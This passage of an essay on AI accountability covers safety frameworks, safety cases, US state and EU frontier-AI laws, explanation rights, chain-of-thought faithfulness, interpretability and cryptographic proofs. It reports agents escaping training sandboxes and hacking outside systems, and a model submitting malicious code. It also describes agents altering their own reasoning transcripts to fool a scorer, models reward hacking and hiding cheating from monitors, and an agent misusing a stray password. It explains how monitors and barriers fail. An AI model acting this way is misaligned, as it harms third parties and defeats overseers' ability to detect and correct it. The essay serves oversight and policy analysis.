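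The strongest proposal of the period came from Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine can go on sale in the United States, and Tutt wanted a similar agency to approve certain classes of new algorithm before anyone could sell or distribute them. He thought that criminal law and lawsuits could not cope with the harms of complex algorithms. His agency would have had three powers:

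- to sort algorithms into classes by their design, their complexity and the harm they could do, including through misuse
- to keep dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective
- to require disclosure and restrict how people used them

Tutt sketched a scale of complexity whose highest level was an algorithm that could improve itself. He anticipated hazards better than most accountability writers, few of whom considered misuse and almost none of whom considered self-improvement. The agency he proposed could also have stopped a release, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-2.

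The proposed agency would approve an algorithm as safe and effective for its intended use, as the FDA does with a drug. A drug trial works because the company has named a disease and researchers can count how many patients recover. The agency would have difficulty testing a general-purpose model this way because the model has no specific intended use to correspond to the disease.

The case for approval still has force because a company that cannot sell its product without good evidence will pay to get that evidence. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to do the research. They contrast approval with fines, which rich technology companies can budget for each year.

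The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applied the FDA's methods to models such as GPT-4. Opponents of licensing included the R Street Institute, whose *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* described pre-market approval as part of an "onslaught" of proposed AI rules. Approval would be slow, and an agency without its own experts would have to rely on what developers told it. By October 2026, even OpenAI supported part of the idea. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release, though testing a model is a much weaker power than forbidding its sale.

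### Safety frameworks and safety cases

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks, documents in which developers set capability thresholds. These frameworks replace the general question of whom a system might harm with specific questions about dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

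OpenAI first applied the higher threshold on 1 September 2026. According to its *Path to Astra*, the Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Later that month the company held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), so a company that follows a framework like this can evidently stop its own release.

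Under AI Now's self-assessment, an agency that has already spent a year choosing a program will be tempted to decide that its drawbacks are acceptable. A developer that sets a threshold, stating in advance what a given test result requires, will find that harder, though it can still rewrite the threshold. Canada's questionnaire already tied duties to levels in 2019, but the newer thresholds base the level on what the model can do, whatever its purpose.

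Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they state how dangerous they think their models are and why. In its report for July 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models to be low, and METR later reviewed that claim.

A safety case is more demanding than an impact assessment. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have required safety cases for decades. The writer starts with a claim, such as "this agent cannot damage outside systems during training", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. These might be that the training computers have no route to the internet and that a monitor would detect any agent that found one. Readers can then challenge each claim separately, which is hard to do with a general discussion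 of impacts.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documents should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A developer assessing its most capable model can compare it only with weaker models, whereas engineers assessing an aircraft can draw on decades of similar aircraft.

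### The state laws and the EU's code

Governments have since turned parts of these voluntary practices into law. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey finds that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

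California's SB 53 came first. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger.

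Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check. They say the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

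New York's law, the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and removed the ban. The ban came closer to Tutt's idea than anything else in the three states, although the developer would still have made the first judgement about the risk.

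The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, offers developers of the most capable models a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The company must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the Californian and European rules.

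The table compares the main elements. The last column combines company practice with the state laws and the EU's code, so not every entry applies to every developer.

| Element | AI Now, 2018 | US bill, 2019 | Frontier models, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the duty | Before an agency commits to a system | Before implementation | Mostly release, with some duties earlier |
| Main harms | Unfairness, bias, lack of due process | Bias, inaccuracy, poor privacy and security | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control |
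| Capability thresholds | No | No | Yes |
| Publication | Yes, with a plain summary | If the company wishes | Frameworks and summaries |
| Public comment | Yes | No | Not on individual models |
| Challenge by affected people | Yes, if necessary in court | No | No comparable right |
| Incident reports | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 keeps the written assessment before release and is stronger than the 2019 bill on publication. Its requirement to report incidents also improves on both earlier texts, because the reports can reveal harms that an assessment missed.

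### Public comment and the right to challenge

The frontier rules dropped the steps in AI Now's process that provided a forum outside the organisation. There are some good reasons for this. A developer that published all its test results would show attackers which safeguards were weak. It would also be hard to decide whom to consult, because a model that can hack may put at risk everyone whose bank or hospital relies on software.

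Neither reason applies to the framework itself. A safety framework is already public and developers revise it fairly rarely, so a company could publish a draft threshold and take comments for thirty days without delaying any model. Nearly a thousand participants joined the drafting of the EU's code, which shows that outsiders are willing to do this work. But the code sets general rules, and residents would have no stage at which to object to a particular model.

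The loss of the right to challenge matters more. Under AI Now's process, a resident could have asked a court to stop the fraud program. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law's heaviest duties begin, and a much smaller share of the largest developers' revenue. Residents can report an incident to the state, and employees who warn of catastrophic risks have some protection against retaliation.

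The EU has more power over developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict or recall a model. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, but a complaint does not suspend a release, and the Commission decides how to respond. In Bovens's terms, the EU has a forum that can impose consequences, but the affected public can only ask it to act.

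The older form of assessment survives in another part of the AI Act. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for purposes such as credit scoring, will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect and explain how people can complain. This assessment resembles AI Now's self-assessment but omits its compulsory public comment period. It is among the high-risk duties that the EU postponed until December 2027.

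### Harms that no one was looking for

*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, examines impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights and identifies a weakness in both the old and the new kinds of assessment. An impact is something an assessor has chosen to measure, such as the difference in a hiring tool's error rates for men and women, while the harm is that a woman unfairly fails to get the job. Someone therefore has to identify the harm before anyone can decide what to measure, and even a thorough assessment can measure the wrong thing.

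Reisman and colleagues cited a case from environmental assessment in which highway planners in Corpus Christi, Texas, failed to anticipate that their project would further isolate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. The case was one reason for consulting affected communities, who are likely to know about harms that officials do not think of. Frontier developers have dropped that consultation and so lost this source of information.

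Data & Society also warned that a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers specified. Inaccurate facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests, which greater accuracy would help prevent, but even accurate facial recognition can frighten people away from a protest. Similarly, a coding agent can do harm by working well for a criminal. Frontier frameworks handle this problem better than the proposals of 2016 to 2020 because they test whether a model is capable enough at certain tasks to be dangerous.

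Their lists also have gaps. The EU's code names four risks, and bias in lending and hiring is not among them, though other laws cover it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is also hard to fit under any of the four, unless the chatbot is manipulating its users.

A developer can also look for the right danger and fail to find it. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model that could work on one task for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. That was a sensible response, but the company learned what to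 test for by using the model.

Testing a model by itself can also miss errors that build up across the parts of a system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a second company's service classifies the result as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a person who was having a bad day. Each part may have passed its own test. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine how the parts affect one another. This could have been easier under AI Now's process, because an agency assesses the whole system where it will be used.

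Incident reports ought to catch some of what the assessments miss, but a reporting duty also needs a definition of an incident. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers and injured no one might not qualify. The EU's code is clearer here because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which it gives developers five days to report.

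### Harm before release

AI Now proposed that the duty begin before procurement. That was early enough for the fraud program, since nobody can lose benefits through a program that no agency has bought. To train the program, the seller fits a formula to old records on its own computers, which can endanger the privacy of the people in the records but does not otherwise affect them.

Training an agent is different because the model takes actions during training, long before its developer decides whether to release it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model learning to use a computer therefore has to operate one during training, and its actions can affect outsiders if the barriers around it fail.

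By August 2026 this had happened at several companies. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to test its models' hacking skills when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on a US congressman's website, also mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Meta's unreleased model had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly. Outside review, which AI Now wanted as a protection, can therefore itself create a danger when the system under review can act.

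OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during a training run that was supposed to have none. OpenAI ended the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a longer list of activities than had stopped in August. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and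 the pause ended on 1 October.

According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any escape. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the barrier fails once in 10,000 attempts and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, an unnoticed escape happens once in a million attempts. A large training run can include millions of attempts, so even that rate could lead to unnoticed escapes. Barrier failures are also not random, because a model that finds a gap can use it again, and training may reward it for doing so.

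The safety case was still useful. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could identify which one had failed and what it had to repair before continuing. An ordinary impact assessment might have included only a conclusion that the risk was low. But OpenAI itself wrote the case, found the fault, chose to pause and decided when to resume. It may have done all of this well, though nobody outside the company had the authority to require any of it.

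A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug, but it must also apply before first testing the drug on people, and the FDA then has thirty days to stop the trial. Tutt's rule applied to sale and distribution, so a developer that was still testing its model would not have needed his agency's permission. An agency modeled more closely on the FDA would have covered frontier AI better. The danger at this stage was foreseeable, since in 2016 IEEE's committee had recommended testing risky systems in closed environments.

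The newer rules do apply before release, but unevenly. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal deployment, meaning the company's use of its own models. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments, normally every three months. Developers following the EU's code are expected to run lighter tests at set points during development. OpenAI's governance framework applies its assessments to internally deployed models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. By November the company had gone further in describing its own practice, with separate sections on research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

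### The EU's inquiries and the research exemption

In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

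Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply until a company puts a model on the market or into service, because it excludes the research, testing and development that come before. The exclusion was meant to protect science, and a university that trains a small model for an experiment should not need a compliance department. It also fits the Act's origin in product safety law, which mainly covers products that people can buy.

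The Commission has two main replies. The stronger is that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Guidelines that the Commission published in 2025 also treat the large pre-training run as the beginning of a model's life. The other reply is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that has broken into another company's computers is acting in the real world. This reply is weaker because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and the developers wanted their agents to stay inside it.

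Those duties fall on a company that places a model on the EU market. The Commission's case is therefore strongest if the model in the test later went on sale or was a version of one already sold, and weakest if it was a research model that never left the company. Other EU law still applies despite the exclusion. Breaking into someone's computer can be a crime whoever does it, but criminal liability generally requires that a person intended the break-in.

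## Explanation

An impact assessment describes a system before it has affected anyone. Someone whose bank has just refused her a loan wants to know the reason for that particular decision. Most of the accountability proposals promised people like her an explanation. The FAT/ML principles, for example, called for decisions to be explained in non-technical terms.

An explanation of a decision identifies the facts about a case that led a system to its result. Transparency about a system is more general. A bank that publishes its scoring method has been transparent, but it has not told any applicant what happened in her case. *Accountability Capture* makes a similar distinction between records from a system, which describe how it ran, and records about it, such as those describing how people built and tested it. Interpretability is the separate task of understanding what a model has learned.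 A person can understand a scoring formula with four numbers by reading it, but nobody could find out why GPT-3 wrote a particular sentence by reading its billions of parameters.

### The dispute over the GDPR

In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. The law did not take effect until 2018, but the phrase spread quickly.

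Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a decision. The only passage that mentions one is Recital 71, which is in the non-binding preamble. The European Parliament had wanted similar words in the binding text, but the final version left them out. The binding articles require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the "envisaged consequences". A company normally has to give this information when it collects someone's data, before it has decided anything, so it can only describe the system in general. People can also ask for the information later under Article 15, but that article uses the same words, and Wachter and her colleagues interpreted them the same way.

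Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. They thought "meaningful" had to mean meaningful to the person concerned, who needs enough information to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate explaining the system from explaining the decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a full description of the model and a copy of the applicant's data together explain her result.

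Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought both sides were arguing over a weak remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they pointed out that the relevant rules covered only decisions that were fully automated and had significant effects, and that few people have the time or expertise to use an explanation. They put more hope in impact assessments, certification and other measures that do not depend on individuals complaining.

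The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of the legal question. Its SCHUFA judgment of 2023 brought credit scores within the rules if lenders rely heavily on them. In February 2025 it ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

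Selbst and Powles were therefore closer to the eventual law. But the court also suggested that a company could explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed almost exactly this with Chris Russell in 2017, which they called counterfactual explanation.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. For example, a benefits officer could not refuse to explain a decision because she had signed the letter herself, if software drafted it. But the right depends on the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed.

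### The refused loan, with numbers

Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant a score *S*:

*S* = 12 + *I* + 2*A* − 10*M*

Here *I* is yearly income in thousands, *A* is years at the current address and *M* is the number of bills missed in the past year. The model converts the score into a probability of default, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*S*/20)). The bank refuses anyone whose *p* is above 0.1, which means anyone with fewer than 44 points.

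An applicant earns 30,000, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one bill. She gets 12 + 30 + 4 − 10 = 36 points, which gives *p* = 0.14, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant has 60 points. The table shows two common ways to explain the refusal.

| Fact | Applicant | Average | Effect on her score | Change that alone would get the loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 30,000 | 40,000 | −10 | 38,000 |
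| Years at address | 2 | 5 | −6 | 6 years |
| Missed bills | 1 | 0.2 | −8 | None missed |

The fourth column is a feature attribution. It divides the 24-point difference between her and the average applicant among the three facts. This is easy here because the formula only adds and subtracts. In a more complicated model, the effect of a low income might depend on whether the applicant has also missed a bill, so the attribution would change with the order in which someone adds the facts. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a fact's effect over every possible order. Three facts have six orders, but fifty have about 3 × 10⁶⁴, so software usually has to estimate the average.

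The last column lists counterfactuals, which are small changes that would have led to a different result. A counterfactual is usually more useful to the applicant than an attribution. Income hurt her score most, but she would have got the loan if she had paid one more bill on time, and paying a bill is easier than earning another 8,000. The bank can tell her this without revealing its formula. It can also mislead her by choosing which counterfactual to mention, for example by telling her only that she would have got the loan with four more years at her address.

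Attributions are perhaps more useful to auditors. A model might lower women's scores because of one fact and raise them because of another, and so approve men and women at equal rates while treating them differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for this, in which a second model predicts each applicant's sex from the attributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently.

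But a company can design a model to mislead the attribution method. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built one that classified defendants purely by race, using the court data behind ProPublica's investigation. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, alter a record slightly and measure how the output changes. Slack's model detected records that looked artificial and classified those by a harmless fact instead, so the methods often identified the harmless fact as the reason. A company's explanation of its own model is therefore weak evidence if the company has something to hide.

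### A run of two hundred steps

Suppose the coding agent, while looking into the crashing payments service, uses the stray password and reads the customer database. A customer finds out and asks why it read her records.

An attribution needs a fixed set of inputs, like the three facts in the loan application. The engineer gave the agent one sentence, but by the time the agent used the password, it had also read forty files, several web pages and the output of its own commands. Most of its input came from its own earlier choices. An attribution might show that an error message at step 140 mattered most, but the message appeared only because of a command at step 90, and that command would need explaining too.

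It is also unclear which decision to explain. The agent opened a configuration file, copied the password into a command, connected to the database and carried on after seeing customers' names. Stopping at any of these points would have protected the customer.

A counterfactual has a different problem, because agents usually choose their words partly at random and the same request can lead to a different run. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of repeating its choice at each of 200 steps, it will repeat the whole run about once in 28,500 attempts. Selbst and Powles's argument about the GDPR, that a system and its input together explain the result, therefore fails for most agents. A developer could replay a run exactly by storing the random numbers and every web page the agent read. But if the developer changes one word of the request, the new run may differ for reasons that have little to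 do with that word.

The best available substitute is to repeat the task many times. If the agent used the password in 40 runs out of 100, but in only five when the engineer told it to stay away from customer data, the missing instruction clearly mattered. Investigators did something similar after a July 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October, they replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, however, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

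Experiments like this explain what a model tends to do, but the customer asked about one run. Only the reasoning the agent wrote down at the time seems to answer her question.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The reasoning is faithful if it includes what influenced the result. Researchers can test this by adding an influence and checking whether it appears in the reasoning.

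Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude in 2023. In one test they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

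Those models had no special training in reasoning, so newer ones might have done better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had it. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint at an answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was also longer on average when it left out the hint, so a detailed explanation is not evidence of an honest one.

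In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than two per cent of the time.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI got a more encouraging result the same year, when they used one model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it had access to the other model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it had access only to the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

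The results differ mainly because the tasks differ in difficulty. A model can use a hint without working anything out, but it may need to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated trick. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to evade a monitor when the task was too hard to do without written reasoning. A monitor also has a lower standard to meet, because it needs only a sign that something is wrong. The customer who asks why the agent read her records needs the true reason, which may be missing even from reasoning that would have alerted a monitor.

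Newer models have weakened this evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. There are already signs of this. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

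The break-in at Hugging Face showed how much an investigation can depend on written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups whose staff spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had extensively researched how to alter their own transcripts because they expected a scoring program to read them. METR found small successful alterations in about seven per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators also could not question the main model afterwards because OpenAI did not make it available.

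Henry concludes that the model seemed impossible to interpret because nobody had examined its internals. This is a fair description of the inquiry, but he accepts that the tools for interpreting such an episode are still at an early stage. He also quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. On that estimate, monitoring the model's written reasoning would have been useful even if the reasoning was imperfect.

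*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. This rule is a better starting point for regulation than a right to explanation, because a developer's training choices affect whether there will be any useful reasoning to disclose.

### Reading the model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. Anthropic says one purpose of this work is to find cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. Its team originally hoped to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they work together. If that succeeded, an investigator could trace an action back to its causes, much as an engineer can with ordinary software.

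The two best-known teams have moved away from that goal. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because current safety work increasingly needs tools for understanding and catching misaligned behaviour.

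One line of this work translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model at one moment, into a written description, and the second rebuilds the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model had internally treated a situation as a test but had not written this in its output.

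Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward these descriptions for being true. The two copies could in principle pass information to each other in a sentence that misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their case studies by other methods, and anyone who used such a description as evidence would have to check it in the same way.

Simpler tools can also help an auditor. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network. Using neurons to detect harmful text generally worked better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped to find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods for making a model forget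 dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A regulator would want to know this about a developer's safeguards, but could easily miss it by testing only the model's answers.

False discoveries are a serious problem for all these methods. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent signs of activity. If noise passes a test once in a thousand times, and researchers test 10,000 points in a dead fish's brain, about ten will appear active. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many popular methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives. Their warning applies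 to the feature attributions used on loan models and to newer tools for language models.

As of December 2026, interpretability is useful for investigating incidents and looking for hidden behaviour. Tools that turn internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. But according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They cannot give the customer a dependable reason why the agent read her records, and only someone with access to the model's internals can use them.

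### Proving that everyone got the same rule

"Accountable Algorithms" (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six other computer scientists and lawyers, proposed an alternative to explanation. It argued that publishing source code often fails to show what a program did, and sometimes reveals too much. It proposed that organisations instead prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

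One of their examples was the American green-card lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results because a software error had drawn about 90 per cent of the winners from the first two days of the entry period. Losing applicants had no way to check the draw for themselves.

Kroll and his co-authors relied on two tools from cryptography. A commitment, like a sealed envelope, hides a number and stops its owner from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing anything else about them. To see how both work, suppose the bank wants to hide the four numbers in its loan formula (12, 1, 2 and −10).

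1. Before anyone applies, the bank picks a random number for each secret number, say 5, 8, 3 and 6. It seals each pair by calculating *C* = *g*^*w* × *h*^*r*, where *w* is the secret number, *r* is the random one, and *g* and *h* are public. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by an enormous prime number, and real random numbers are hundreds of digits long. The bank publishes the four results, *C*₀ to *C*₃.
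2. The applicant's facts are 30, 2 and 1. She calculates *C*₀ × *C*₁³⁰ × *C*₂² × *C*₃. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so she now has a sealed version of her own score, 12 + 30 + 4 − 10 = 36. The random numbers combine in the same way, to 5 + 240 + 6 + 6 = 257.
3. The bank tells her 36 and 257. She calculates *g*³⁶ × *h*²⁵⁷ and checks that it matches her result from the second step. If the bank had used a different formula for her, the two would not match.

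She has learned her score without learning any of the four secret numbers. But four applicants with different facts could compare scores and work out the whole formula, so this version protects the secret badly.

A zero-knowledge proof solves this by replacing the third step. The bank keeps the score secret and proves only that it is below 44. It subtracts the score from 43, which leaves 7, and writes that as seven binary digits, 0000111. It seals each digit separately, and the applicant checks that the sealed digits add up to the sealed difference. The bank also answers a random challenge for each digit, which it would have a negligible chance of passing if the digit were not 0 or 1. A score of 44 or more would leave a negative number, which seven binary digits cannot express this way, so the refusal must have followed the formula.

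Every applicant checks against the same four published numbers, so the bank cannot secretly use a harsher formula for someone it dislikes. But the proof does not show whether the formula is fair or sensible. Australia's government could have committed itself to the Robodebt formula in 2015 and proved that it averaged everyone's income in the same way. Kroll and his co-authors knew this and suggested that an organisation could also prove that its rule met a particular standard of fairness, but someone would first have to choose the standard.

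### Proofs for language models

Procedural regularity works for any calculation that someone can fix in advance, even if there is no applicant and no decision about a person, so it has carried over to general-purpose models better than explanation has. A language model's output also comes from arithmetic, but far more of it, and some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, are difficult to prove.

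*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) applied short zero-knowledge proofs to test results. A developer commits to a model's parameters and proves how that model scored, and users can later challenge the developer to show it is serving the same model. The paper demonstrated this only on models up to small transformers. By November 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had adapted a DeepSeek model so that its owner could prove its outputs correct without revealing its parameters.

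A year later Anthropic and outside cryptographers released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two ways users can get a reply from the wrong model. A company that relays requests may substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker may tamper with the text in transit.

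The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the model takes about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Making the proof is the most demanding step, with an overhead of about 72 times that of running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

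Few companies would pay that for every reply, but they might only need to prove a sample. If a provider records a million replies and an auditor then picks 1,000 at random and demands proofs, the extra cost is about seven per cent. If the provider had used a cheaper model for one reply in a hundred, the auditor would miss every substitution about once in 23,000 audits. The system itself could still contain errors, because the team does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its working code all match.

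For the coding agent, such a proof could show that the command containing the password came from the model the company had rented, not a cheaper substitute, and that no attacker had altered it. This would settle part of the question of who is responsible, but the customer would still not know why the model had produced the command.

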